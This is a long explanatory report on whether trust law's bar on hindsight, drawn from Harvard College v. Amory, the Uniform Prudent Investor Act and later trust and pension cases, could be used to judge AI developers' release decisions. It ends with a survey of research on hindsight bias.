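# Judging AI release decisions without hindsight: can the prudent man standard of trust law govern liability for AI harm?

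## What is the prudent man standard, and why compare an AI release to a trustee's investment?

The prudent man standard is a rule of trust law that requires trustees, who manage property for someone else, to act with the care, skill and caution of a prudent person. If a careful investment loses money, the trustee need not make up the loss, because courts judge the choice by what the trustee could have known at the time.

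An AI developer, meaning the company that trains a model and decides whether, when and how to release it, makes decisions similar to a trustee's. It can test the model for months and still not know what millions of users will do with it. If the model contributes to harm, a court may have to decide whether the developer must pay damages. The court could ask the same question it would ask about a trustee's investment, which is whether the decision was prudent given what the developer could have known at the time.

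In a trust, one person hands property to a trustee, who holds legal title to it and manages it for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary. A trustee is the standard example of a fiduciary, a person who holds power over another's affairs and must use it for that person's good. The duty of loyalty forbids trustees to manage the property for their own benefit, and the duty of prudence sets the level of care they must take. The beneficiary usually finds it hard to remove the trustee and cannot leave by selling their interest, so the threat of a lawsuit is the main check on the trustee, as *The Prudent Investor Rule and Trust Asset Allocation* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2010) explains.

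Lawyers and economists also distinguish between judging a decision ex ante, as it looked before the outcome was known, and ex post, looking back afterward. A lawsuit over a loss always comes ex post, but the prudent man standard requires the court to judge the decision ex ante.

### Harvard College v. Amory

The standard goes back to the will of John McLean, a Boston merchant who died in October 1823 and left an estate of about $228,000 (Dale 2011, *Prudence Perverted*). McLean put $50,000 in trust. His widow, Ann, was to have the income for life, and after her death Harvard College and the Massachusetts General Hospital would share the capital equally. He named two of Ann's relatives, Jonathan and Francis Amory, as trustees, and told them to lend the money on good security or invest it in "safe and productive stock" as they judged best.

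The college and the hospital wanted something more certain, and in December 1823 they offered to take the whole $50,000 and pay the widow a fixed $3,000 a year. The Amorys refused, since McLean had told them to do the investing. They offered a compromise that tied half of the widow's income to the dividends of two manufacturing companies. The institutions turned that down and wrote that they did not consider an investment "in trade or manufactories" safe.

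The Amorys went ahead and put a little over half of the fund into manufacturing shares, just under a third into insurance companies and the rest into banks. The hospital objected in the probate court, which supervises the estates of the dead, but lost in February 1824 and did not appeal.

The choice looked good at first, as shares in the Merrimack Manufacturing Company, one of the firms in the fund, rose 20 percent by December 1825. But by October 1828, when Francis Amory, the only surviving trustee, presented his final account, the fund had fallen 41 percent, to $29,450. Over the same years the widow had received more than $20,000 in dividends. Together, the dividends and the remaining fund roughly equaled what McLean had left, but the loss fell on the college and the hospital, which asked the courts to make Amory cover it.

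Amory won in the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in 1830. In *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory*, Justice Samuel Putnam considered the supposedly safe alternatives and found risk in all of them. Government credit had sunk at the end of the last war. Land values fluctuated, and a title to land could fail even after a careful search. "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard," he wrote. A trustee must therefore act faithfully and with sound discretion, and should look to "how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs" when investing for the long term rather than speculating. That means weighing both the likely income and the likely safety of the capital. Putnam's practical reason for the rule was that no prudent person would become a trustee if trustees had to cover losses that occurred without any neglect or bad faith.

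The case is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Putnam had a second ground for the decision, that the unappealed ruling of 1824 had already settled the matter. Dale therefore regards the famous passage as "at best an alternative holding and at worst mere dictum", meaning a remark the court did not need to make to decide the case. Putnam also wrote that these particular trustees, whom McLean had trusted so fully, should answer only for "gross neglect and wilful mismanagement", a much lower standard than ordinary prudence. A post on the law blog The Faculty Lounge, *Harvard College v. Amory* (2013), reads the case more sceptically, as a dispute that had more to do with dividing income from capital between a widow and the institutions that would inherit after her.

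Later lawyers still adopted the passage. Most of them took it to mean that courts should judge whether the trustee's way of deciding was sound and disregard the result, which is the reading given in the magazine Financial History (2024).

### From prudent man to prudent investor

Putnam's flexible test competed for a century with a stricter approach. After the South Sea Bubble, a speculative mania in London, burst in 1720, English judges drew up lists of proper trust investments that favoured government bonds and mortgages over shares. Many American states copied the idea. New York's highest court held in 1869 that common stock was imprudent in itself, and by 1900 most states had list statutes. In the 1940s the American Bankers Association sponsored a model law based on the Amory formula, and most states then dropped their lists. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff describe how courts nevertheless turned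 the results of individual cases into fixed sub-rules about what a trustee could buy, and judged each holding by itself. In 1985 a Massachusetts appeals judge, Kass, could still describe the 1830 rule as "essentially unmodified" in *First National Bank v. Aloisi*. Its wording was, but many courts had come to apply it much more rigidly than the wording required.

The correction came from finance, where the economist Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 that the risk of a group of investments depends on how their prices move in relation to one another, so adding a volatile share can make the whole group safer. The American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements, built this idea into its Restatement of Trusts in 1992. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, followed in 1994 with the Uniform Prudent Investor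 Act. The new version is called the prudent investor standard, though people still use "prudent man" for both versions. Under the Act, courts judge the portfolio as a whole. No type of asset is off limits in itself, trustees must normally diversify, and they may delegate investment work if they choose and supervise the agent with care. By 2010 every state had some version of the new rule. Dale quotes the lawyer Bevis Longstreth, whose 1986 book helped bring about the reform: "Prudence is demonstrated by the process through which risk is managed."

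Schanzenbach and Sitkoff compared federal banking data from 1986 to 1997 and found that the reform changed how trustees invested. After a state adopted the new rule, institutional trustees held about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more stock and correspondingly less in "safe" assets. So the standard affects how much risk trustees take, as well as who pays for losses afterwards. Applying it to AI would probably also affect how much risk developers take when they release a system.

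### Negligence, strict liability and the reasonable person

Tort law, not trust law, normally governs injuries caused by products. It decides when one person must compensate another for harm. Under negligence, a defendant pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it caused, however careful it was. Suppose a company tests an AI system by every sensible method then available, and the system later harms a user with dangerous medical advice that none of the tests had revealed. The company probably owes nothing under negligence, but it must pay under strict liability.

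Prudence falls on the negligence side of that line. The official comments to the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, reprinted in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995), describe prudence as "essentially relational or comparative" and liken it to the "reasonable person" rule of tort law. A prudent trustee behaves as other trustees in the same position would. Courts therefore compare professionals with prudent professionals and amateurs with prudent amateurs, and a trustee's private belief that all was well does not settle whether the trustee acted prudently.

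Although the two rules are close, trust law is still useful, mostly because the Act spells out its rules. It expressly bars hindsight, which the drafters explained with the remark "Trustees are not insurers." It also lists what a trustee must do, such as checking the relevant facts and fitting the level of risk to the purpose of the trust. Negligence also depends on what a defendant could have foreseen, but judges have worked out what the law requires largely case by case.

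Comparing trustees with their peers has a weakness, though, because they may all be careless in the same way. Under tort law, a common practice can still be negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the risks of advanced AI, illustrates this with an American case from 1932 about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs of the time had none either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care. This matters more for AI than for trusts, because only a few companies build the most capable models, and a standard that simply copied their common practice would let them set it for themselves.

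### What a developer decides, and when

A trustee can buy shares in an afternoon. A release decision, which makes a model or an update available to users, involves a series of choices over a longer period, and the developer knows different things at each point.

The developer first trains the model by running an enormous amount of text and other data through a neural network, adjusting the network's internal numbers until it produces useful output. Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand, so the developer has to test the model before release to find out what it can do. Staff, and sometimes outside specialists, give the model standard problems, try to provoke harmful answers, and check whether it could help someone carry out, say, a cyberattack. These tests can cover only a small part of what users will later try. The developer also picks the tests and decides when to stop, so it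 partly controls how much it knows about the model.

After seeing the results, the developer chooses safeguards, such as training the model further to refuse certain requests or adding filters that screen its inputs and outputs. It also chooses how to give people access. It may keep the model on its own servers and offer it through an app, open it to a small group of customers first, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) for anyone to download. Publishing the weights is hard to undo, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

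After launch, usage records, complaints and outside researchers' reports reveal problems that no test had caught. Monitoring means reading this material and acting on it, for example by tightening a filter, retraining the model, going back to an earlier version or withdrawing the product. An update can introduce new faults, so each update is a new release decision. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, lists other ongoing choices, including revisions to an assistant's persona, its memory and the thresholds at which it intervenes. Lange writes that whatever feature of the system a user deals with is "a feature the developer chose, maintains, and may revise".

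Trust law has counterparts for much of this. The Act requires trustees to make a reasonable effort to verify facts, and its drafters cite a 1977 California case in which trustees lent money against undeveloped land without having it appraised. The court held them liable for the losses. A developer that released a model without testing it would be in much the same position. The Act's duty to manage investments also includes monitoring them, and a trustee must dispose of an investment within a reasonable time if it was proper when bought but has become unsuitable. A trustee who keeps such an investment resembles a developer that leaves a model unchanged as reports of harm accumulate.

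### An untested comparison

The comparison is attractive because both the trustee and the developer must act before they know how things will turn out, and both face judgment after a loss. The Amory case shows why that timing is a problem. Putnam observed that if the hospital had appealed in 1824, a court would probably have heard the appeal before the fund as a whole had lost any value. The trustees' choice of shares would have been the same, but the complaint against it would have looked much weaker.

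Still, no statute, judgment or scholarly paper appears to apply the trust standard wholesale to AI developers, so this report treats the fit as a hypothesis to be tested. Lange comes closest, arguing that developers of assistants that people rely on over long periods owe those users the fiduciary duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. But Lange does not treat developers as trustees. A trustee's duties come with the office, whereas Lange bases a developer's duties on what it has undertaken to do for its users, including what the product's design leads them to expect. Those duties are owed to users, and a developer can breach them without harming anyone, so they are a poor guide to compensation for a stranger who gets hurt when someone else uses the model.

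Other writers use parts of the idea. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that conversational agents should meet a standard like the one that binds lawyers and investment managers, and offers it as a principle for both designers and the law. *Operational Agency* (2026) has the closest wording in tort law. It holds a "reasonable AI developer" to the standard of "a prudent expert", though this is still a form of professional negligence.

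*Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws instead on agency law, which covers people who act on another's behalf. It warns that if the law requires more care from systems built for a specialised field, well-funded developers may decide not to build them. Trust law shares this difficulty because the Uniform Prudent Investor Act requires trustees with special expertise to use it, but a professional trustee charges for that expertise and has a client who asked for it.

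Francis Amory did not have to repay the losses in McLean's fund, so they fell on the beneficiaries McLean had chosen. A developer that took equal care would likewise be asking not to pay for the harm its AI caused, including harm sometimes suffered by people who had never used its product or agreed to any of the risk.

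## How do courts judge a trustee without hindsight, and when does hindsight return?

Section 8 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act bars hindsight in a single sentence. Courts judge whether a trustee complied by "the facts and circumstances existing at the time" of the trustee's decision or action, "and not by hindsight." The drafters took the idea from a 1991 Illinois statute. In their comment, which the Maine Legislature reprinted, they write that "Trustees are not insurers" and that, in the language of economics, the standard is "ex ante, not ex post."

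Not all the states that adopted the Act kept this sentence intact. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Reviewing compliance* (2021) repeats it unchanged. Massachusetts, the home of the Amory case, leaves out the last four words, so the Massachusetts Legislature's *Determination of compliance with prudent investor rule* refers only to the facts and circumstances at the time. The omission probably changes little, because a judge who looks only at the facts of the time already excludes later ones. Later events can still help prove what those facts were. Suppose a bank collapses and its accounts turn out to have been false for years. The collapse helps show that the accounts were already false when a trustee bought the bank's shares, but not that a careful trustee would have found out.

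The New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance* adds to the rule. It requires courts to judge the trustee's conduct, not the investment returns, and provides that a trustee's failure to match a financial index "is not evidence" of a breach. Elsewhere, a beneficiary can at least argue that ten years of poor returns suggest the trustee was not paying attention. A clause like New Hampshire's in an AI statute might stop an injured person from arguing that a developer must have tested its model carelessly because the model did more harm than rival models.

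### What a court examines instead

A court sets the result aside and looks at what the trustee did beforehand. The comments to the Act suggest that it would ask whether the trustee read the audit reports or checked the title to the land, whether a professional trustee used the skill it had advertised, and whether the costs were reasonable for a fund of that size.

The court also asks whether the level of risk suited the trust. The drafters contrast a trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means with one that accumulates money for a rich young heir. Shares that are a prudent investment for the heir could be imprudent for the widow, and a court can judge this without knowing how the shares later performed.

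Diversification works similarly. The drafters give the example of an investor who owned only international oil companies in 1973, the year of the Arab oil embargo. Those shares fell while the shares of domestic oil and coal producers rose. Nobody could be expected to predict the embargo, but the investor could have reduced the danger by spreading the money across industries. The drafters call the risk of not doing so uncompensated, because the market pays no extra return for taking it. A lopsided portfolio is visible as soon as the trustee creates or inherits it, which may be why it appears so often in successful claims.

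A new trustee has to review the holdings it has taken over and sell unsuitable ones within a reasonable time. The 1959 Restatement of Trusts suggested that a year was ordinarily reasonable, but the 1992 version set no fixed period. A trustee who carefully chooses and supervises an agent is not liable for the agent's decisions.

Courts reconstruct all this from memos, committee minutes, account reviews and the testimony of the people involved. Documents written before the loss are especially valuable because their writers did not know it would happen. They may be needed decades later. Mella (2025), in *Matter of JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A. (Waletzky—Rockefeller)*, considered objections to share sales that began in 1967 and to gaps in the bank's records.

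### Two trustees who won

In 1952 the Empire Trust Company set up a common trust fund, which pools the money of many trusts to invest it together. The Bank of New York took over the fund in 1966 when the two companies merged. State law required the trustee of such a fund to present its accounts to a court every four years. Most beneficiaries had too little at stake to read them closely, so the court appointed a lawyer, known as a guardian ad litem, to review the accounts for them.

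The guardian reviewed the four years up to September 30, 1968, and challenged four holdings: the aircraft maker Boeing; the drug company Parke, Davis; the retailer Mercantile Stores; and the publisher Harcourt, Brace & World. He went through the bank's records and questioned its senior investment staff and three of its analysts. The trial judge dismissed two of the complaints and wanted a trial on Boeing and Parke, Davis. An appeals court then dismissed the remaining two.

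New York's highest court agreed on December 20, 1974, in *In re the Accounting of the Bank of New York*. The lower appeals court had relied partly on the fund's substantial overall growth, but Jones (1974) held that an overall gain could not excuse an imprudent purchase, since trustees would otherwise be immune whenever the market rose. He examined the four investments and found "evidence of attention and consideration with reference to each decision made". Courts do not "demand investment infallibility", he wrote, and an error of judgment is not enough to make a trustee pay.

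Jones's opinion contains no loss figures and no account of what the analysts thought about Boeing, because he saw no useful purpose in describing the analysis. He also warned that procedures acceptable in this case might not be good enough at another time.

A federal case decided under New York law four years later gives more detail. In 1965 the businessman Henry Rousseau created four trusts, one for each of his daughters, with the United States Trust Company as trustee. He gave the trusts shares in companies whose managers he knew, or urged the trustee to buy them. The holdings in Clorox, the building materials firm Evans Products and the swimming pool maker Coleco were worth about $940,000 when he died in February 1972, and $93,000 by January 1975. The beneficiaries sued the trustee for not selling in time.

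Weinfeld (1978), in *Stark v. United States Trust Co. of NY*, found for the trustee after a trial. The trustee's economists had badly misread the period, forecasting in November 1972 that there would be no recession. Weinfeld accepted that their forecasts had a reasonable basis at the time. The portfolio manager, Karen Loud, and her assistant had reviewed the trusts more than forty times between 1972 and 1975. Loud had followed the news about each company and concluded, as many outside analysts did, that the market was undervaluing Clorox.

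The beneficiaries pointed out that Loud had left no notes showing that she had read the reports in the Clorox file. Weinfeld believed her testimony and refused to hold that a trustee must put its own analysis in writing. The beneficiaries also pointed out that in March 1974 the company's own analyst had recommended a less favourable rating for Evans, and a committee had overruled the recommendation. Weinfeld did not treat this as proof of carelessness, because the committee had considered the advice and had reasons for expecting the price to recover. He asked the beneficiaries' lawyer when the trustee should have sold, and the lawyer could not name a date.

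The trust documents also protected the trustee by allowing it to keep the shares Rousseau had contributed and excusing it from the resulting losses. Weinfeld considered those clauses an equally good reason to dismiss the claim. But he made clear that the trustee would have won without them, even under the higher standard the beneficiaries proposed for professionals.

### A trustee who lost

Rodney Janes, a businessman and former New York state senator, died on May 26, 1973, leaving about $3.5 million. His shares were worth $2.5 million, and about 71 percent of that was in Eastman Kodak, where he held 13,232 shares worth about $135 each. Most of the estate was to go into three trusts for his widow, Cynthia, who was 72, and for charities. A bank that later became part of Lincoln First Bank managed the estate with her and was the sole trustee.

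On August 9, 1973, the bank's investment officer wrote a memo proposing to sell 800 of the Kodak shares to raise cash. He recommended keeping the rest of the portfolio until the trusts received their money. As the first appeal court noted in *Will of Janes, Matter of*, the memo did not mention the risk of holding so much of one stock. On September 5 the bank's staff met Mrs. Janes, who had no business experience, and she agreed to sell about 1,200 more shares. They told her the bank would keep the others, but did not discuss what she needed to know to make an informed choice.

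Kodak traded at about $139 on the day of that meeting. It fell to $109 by the end of the year, $63 a year later, and $40 in March 1978. When the bank filed its first accounts in February 1980, the price was $47.

Mrs. Janes and the state's attorney general, who represented the charities, asked the court to impose a surcharge, an order that a trustee or executor make good a loss from its own money. The bank replied that their complaint was "nothing more than a hindsight observation". It argued that it had watched the shares continuously and had deliberately kept the stock of a great company. The United States Trust Company had succeeded with much the same defence in a case about the same stock market crash.

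The trial judge in *In re the Estate of Janes*, Ciaccio, rejected it in 1995, mostly on evidence from before the fall. The bank's records had "concentration" stamped next to the Kodak holding. Its expert witness thought that anything over 20 percent in a single stock was a concentration. Its investment officer testified that such a holding was acceptable if the company was sound, the shares paid an adequate income and the customer had consented.

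Ciaccio agreed that Kodak was a sound company, but he thought its 1.1 percent yield was too low for an elderly widow and for charities. Mrs. Janes had said that she "loved Kodak", but he refused to treat that as informed consent, and nobody had asked the charities. So the bank had failed the test its own officer described, on facts it knew in 1973. Its regular reviews did not excuse it, because Ciaccio found that its response to that year's turmoil was "to do nothing".

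The bank argued before the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, that a failure to diversify could not be imprudent unless something else was wrong with the investment. In *Estate of Janes, Matter of* (1997), the court refused to limit the duty so rigidly. Its May 1 decision left the bank with a surcharge of $4,065,029. Ciaccio had set it at $6,080,269, but the first appeal court had reduced it.

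Rousseau's daughters lost their case even though their holdings fell more steeply than those of the Janes estate, which won. Ciaccio attributed the difference to the trust documents in the earlier Rousseau case and to its holdings being less concentrated. Nobody could have known in August 1973 that Kodak would lose two-thirds of its value, but the list of holdings already showed that most of a widow's money was in that one stock.

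In another Kodak case, *In re Hunter*, the New York courts upheld findings that a trustee had never made a plan to diversify its Kodak holding and had broken its own internal policies. In *In the Matter of JP Morgan Chase Bank, N.A.* (2015), the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reversed the trial court and cleared the successor of the bank in the Janes case of negligence in three trusts. By then New York had adopted the prudent investor rule, which requires diversification unless the trustee reasonably decides that the beneficiaries are better off without it (New York Appellate Digest, 2015). Courts could therefore surcharge a trustee for losses on Kodak stock in one trust and not in another.

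### Pension cases and the value of a bad result as evidence

Much of the recent American case law concerns retirement plans. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires those who run private plans to act with the care of a prudent person "under the circumstances then prevailing". Federal judges have read those words as also barring hindsight.

In *DiFelice v. U.S. Airways* (2007), a federal appeals court considered an airline's decision to keep its own shares as an option in its employees' retirement plan after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The airline filed for bankruptcy in August 2002, but the court ruled in its favour and explained that hindsight may count neither against a fiduciary nor for it. A trustee who puts a whole fund into one company's shares without investigating them has therefore acted imprudently even if the price doubles, although there is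 then no loss to repay. A developer that released an untested model would be in the same position if, by luck, the model hurt nobody.

The same court would not let the airline defend a risky fund by pointing to the safer ones on the menu. Each fund had to be a prudent choice in itself, because an employee could put all their savings into it. So whether courts apply the modern rule and judge the portfolio as a whole depends on who chooses the mix of investments.

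*PBGC v. Morgan Stanley* (2013) concerned whether a heavy loss was enough for a lawsuit to go forward. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal agency that insures pensions, sued over a hospital plan that had lost money on mortgage-backed securities in the financial crisis. It argued that the manager should have noticed the warning signs in the housing market. The appeals court upheld the dismissal. It held that general trouble in the mortgage market and falling prices did not show that the manager had reason to think these particular securities were a bad investment at the price. A plaintiff does not need inside knowledge of how the manager decided, but must allege facts suggesting that a proper investigation at the time would have revealed the problem.

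That requirement is hard on plaintiffs, since the defendant usually holds the minutes and memos that would reveal a careless process. The Supreme Court took up a version of this problem in *Anderson v. Intel*. After the 2008 crisis, the managers of Intel's retirement funds moved large amounts into hedge funds, private equity and commodities. By the end of 2013, one fund had up to 36.71 percent of its assets in these categories, according to *ERISA Meaningful Benchmark Rule* (Poindexter, 2026). The strategy reduced losses in bad years, but the funds lagged behind more conventional ones during the long rise in share prices that followed, and former employees sued.

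A federal appeals court ruled against them in May 2025. It treated prudence as a duty about process, and held that earning less than funds with different aims did not suggest a faulty process. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards* (2026), the question for the justices is whether such a complaint must contain a "meaningful benchmark", an investment similar enough to make the comparison fair. Poindexter reports that several regional appeals courts already required one, while the court covering Pennsylvania was more flexible.

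The ERISA Industry Committee, an employers' group, joined a brief urging the justices to reject comparisons with better-performing investments picked after the fact. The argument has force because in any year some fund will have done better than the one being challenged. But if courts require the comparison fund to be too similar, they may also reject claims from people whose managers were careless, because no similar fund exists.

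The justices heard the case on October 6, 2026, and appeared likely to side with Intel, according to Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit*. They appear not to have decided it by early December. Their decision will concern what a plaintiff must allege at the start of a case, and the bar on hindsight is not in dispute. Someone injured by an AI system would face a similar obstacle, because the developer holds the test results and a fair comparison with another model may be hard to find.

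### Company directors get more deference

American corporate law protects directors from hindsight more strongly than trust law protects trustees. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, a judge will not ask whether the decision was reasonable. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, carelessness rebuts it only if it amounts to gross negligence. The Delaware Supreme Court found gross negligence in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), where directors had approved the sale of their company after a meeting of about two hours, without reading the merger agreement. The price was well above the market price of the shares, but that did not excuse how the directors had reached their decision. A trustee gets no such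 presumption and can be liable for ordinary carelessness. The rule for directors is closer to the "gross neglect" that Putnam mentioned in the Amory case than to the prudence standard that later lawyers took from that case. An AI developer would therefore be much safer under the directors' rule, and anyone who proposes to judge its releases without hindsight needs to say which rule they mean.

### The duty to monitor

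Courts may properly consider later events when a trustee has a continuing duty. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), employees complained that their retirement plan offered retail versions of certain mutual funds when cheaper but otherwise almost identical versions were available to large investors. The plan had added three of the funds in 1999 and three in 2002. The employees did not sue until 2007, and ERISA generally allows six years to sue, so the lower courts held that they were too late to challenge the 1999 funds.

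The Supreme Court disagreed unanimously. It drew on trust law to hold that a trustee has a continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones, separate from the duty to choose them carefully. A claim could therefore be timely if the failure to monitor occurred within the six years, even if the original purchase did not. The justices did not decide how often or how thoroughly the plan's managers should have reviewed the funds, and sent the case back.

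None of this requires a court to use the hindsight that section 8 forbids. The court judges a review in 2005 by what the trustee could have known in 2005, which includes everything that had happened since 1999. But this can greatly affect a defendant, because a trustee cannot rely forever on having been careful once. Weinfeld found that Loud had kept reconsidering Rousseau's shares as the news changed, while Ciaccio found that the bank had kept reviewing Kodak without dealing with the concentration.

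A fall in price does not by itself oblige the trustee to sell. Weinfeld wrote that there was no "magic percentage of decline" at which a trustee had to sell. A trustee that sells after every fall may lock in losses. But later events do give the trustee new facts to consider. For a developer, the first reports of harm would be such facts, even if nobody could have expected them at launch.

### Would a careful trustee have done the same?

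Even after a beneficiary proves that a trustee's process was careless, the court must decide whether the carelessness caused the loss. A trustee may fail to investigate and still make the choice that a careful investigation would have supported. The court therefore has to work out what decision a careful process would have produced.

The leading example is *Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment Committee* (2014). In 1999 RJR Nabisco separated its tobacco business from its food business. The tobacco company's retirement plan still held funds invested in shares of the Nabisco food companies. A small group of employees discussed the matter for an hour at most and decided to remove those funds from the plan. The plan sold the shares in January 2000, after their price had dropped sharply. Later that year the investor Carl Icahn made a bid that set off a contest for the companies, and the shares soared.

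The trial judge found that the process had been careless, but held that the company owed nothing because a prudent fiduciary could have made the same decision. The appeals court rejected that test. It held that, after proof of a breach and a loss, the fiduciary must show that a prudent person would more likely than not have made the same decision. This is much harder to prove than that a prudent person could have made it, so the choice of test could decide the case.

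The trial judge reconsidered the evidence and found that a prudent fiduciary would have sold, and the appeals court upheld that finding in 2017. The takeover bid could not show what a careful fiduciary would have done in January 2000, though it made the sale look foolish. Other federal appeals courts leave the burden with the plaintiff throughout, as the Eleventh Circuit did in *Pizarro v. Home Depot* (2024).

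Shifting the burden gives the trustee a reason to keep good records, because a trustee that never considered the alternatives will struggle to prove what it would have concluded. It also puts a trustee whose process breached its duty at a disadvantage in court, even if the final decision was sound. If a developer had skipped a safety test, a court would similarly have to decide whether the test would have exposed the fault and whether a prudent developer would then have delayed the release. The outcome might depend on which side had the burden of proof.

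### Investments that the trust forbids

The prudence standard applies only to decisions that the trustee has the power to make, and the person who creates the trust can narrow or widen that power. If the trust document forbids investment in shares and the trustee buys some anyway, the trustee is generally liable for the loss, even if it chose the shares carefully and the purchase looked sensible at the time.

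Courts used to apply this strict approach to whole classes of assets. In *King v Talbot*, the 1869 New York case that ruled out common stock as a trust investment, Woodruff noted that English law confined trustees to the public debt. The modern Act leaves such exclusions to the trust's own terms and protects a trustee who reasonably relies on them. English courts can also excuse a trustee who acted honestly and reasonably, under a 1925 statute, so even under the strict approach care can matter as a reason to excuse a breach.

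Likewise, if a statute prohibited a certain kind of AI release outright, a developer that went ahead could not defend itself by showing that its safety tests were thorough.

### Measuring the loss

Courts freely use later events to calculate what the trustee owes. *Calculating Damages Over Mismanaged Assets* (Benjamin, Smith and Kazazian, 2005) quotes New York's formula, which comes from the Janes case. The court takes the value of the stock on the date when the trustee should have sold it and subtracts what the trustee eventually received for it, or its value at the time of the accounting if it is still unsold. The first figure depends on an ex ante judgment about prudence, while the second can only be known later.

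The choice of date can greatly change the result. The Janes estate still had 11,320 Kodak shares in February 1980, when they were worth about $47 each. The loss on those shares comes to about $1.04 million if it is measured from September 1973, when the price was $139. If the court had decided that a prudent bank would have sold at the end of 1974, at $63, the loss would have been only about $181,000. Courts may also add interest for the years the money was missing, which helps explain why the actual surcharge was so much larger. Benjamin and colleagues, writing for practising lawyers, remark that the formula looks simple but has proved very difficult to apply.

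Ciaccio had used even more hindsight. He measured the loss by what the money would have earned by the time of the trial if the bank had moved it into its own diversified share fund in August 1973, which produced the figure of just over $6 million. The first appeal court replaced that figure with the value of the capital lost, and the state's highest court agreed. Both methods rely on events after the breach, but Ciaccio's also gave the beneficiaries the gains from a rising market.

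Courts in Canada and Britain have gone further in explaining why hindsight belongs at this stage. In *Canson Enterprises v. Boughton* (1991), a lawyer hid from the buyers of some land that a middleman was making a secret profit on the sale. The buyers built a warehouse on the land, and it began to sink because engineers and a pile-driving firm had made mistakes. The buyers tried to recover from the lawyer what the engineers and the firm could not pay, but the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the claim. Justice Beverley McLachlin, who agreed with the result for her own reasons, wrote that a court should assess the loss from a breach of trust "with the full benefit of hindsight". In her view, the loss did not have to be foreseeable, but the breach had to have caused it in a common-sense way, and the lawyer's silence had not caused the warehouse to sink.

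The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, adopted her approach in *Target Holdings v. Redferns* (1995). A lender had given its solicitors about £1.5 million to hold until a property purchase was complete. The solicitors paid the money out too early, which was a breach of trust. The lender later received the mortgage it had bargained for, but the property was worth far less than a valuer had claimed and eventually sold for £500,000. The lower appeal court had ordered the solicitors to restore the difference. The Lords reversed the order because the lender might well have lost the same money if the solicitors had waited. They held that a court should assess compensation at the date of trial, using what it knows by then.

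Britain's Supreme Court applied the rule to clearer facts in *AIB Group v. Mark Redler* (2014). A bank lent £3.3 million against a house on condition that its solicitors first pay off an earlier mortgage. The solicitors mistakenly left about £309,000 of that mortgage unpaid, so the earlier lender kept first claim on the house. The borrowers defaulted, and the house sold for £1.2 million. The bank sought almost its whole loss, about £2.4 million. The court awarded about £274,000, because the bank would have lost most of the money even if the solicitors had followed their instructions.

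Hindsight helped the defendants in these cases because it let them show that obedience would not have prevented most of the damage. In the Janes case it worked against the bank, which had to pay for a fall it could not have fully predicted. Courts therefore exclude hindsight when deciding whether there was a breach, but use it when deciding the remedy. A court that applied this rule to an AI release could ignore the injuries when deciding whether the developer had been prudent, and then count every injury the breach caused.

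The court would have to decide separately whether to also adopt McLachlin's view of foreseeability. Negligence law generally limits damages to harm of a foreseeable kind, so a developer subject to a trustee's remedy as well as a trustee's standard could owe more than an ordinary negligent company.

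## Does knowing the outcome distort judgment or inform it?

Even when a rule requires a court to ignore the outcome, the judge or juror still knows what happened. Psychologists have found that this knowledge tends to make an outcome look more predictable than it was (hindsight bias). It also leads people to think worse of a decision that turned out badly, even when they know exactly how likely the bad result was (outcome bias). Both biases could lead a court to blame a careful trustee or developer. But careless people cause more harm than careful ones, so a bad outcome can be evidence of carelessness, and a court that disregards it completely may let careless defendants escape liability.

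### Fischhoff's experiments and later replications

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on this question in 1975. Students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read only the background, and others also read how the event had ended, though most of these endings were false. All the students then estimated how likely each of four possible endings had been. In all 24 comparisons, the students who had read an ending rated it more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

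In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending but had to answer as they would have without knowing it. A court that applies a bar on hindsight has much the same task. On average, the students still rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher than people who had never seen it.

Attempts to repeat this second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) found the bias again among 890 people. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and only a small effect after pooling all its comparisons. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one more attempt, which failed in 2024, in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*.

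*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and also found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. The bias does not appear on every measure. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, although their memories of their own predictions shifted towards what had happened.

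### Mock jurors and a flooded bakery

A small average effect can still decide lawsuits. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording with slides of the speakers. In the story, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch it in winter, when the river carried no traffic. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. Hiring one was worth the money only if the chance of a flood was above 10 percent a year, and the researchers told the students to use that threshold.

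One group of 25 students acted as a planning committee deciding whether the city should hire the operator, and only 6 of them (24 percent) were in favor. The other 51 students heard essentially the same testimony as evidence in a trial, after ice and a loose barge had jammed under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. Of these students, 29 (57 percent) held the city liable for not having hired an operator.

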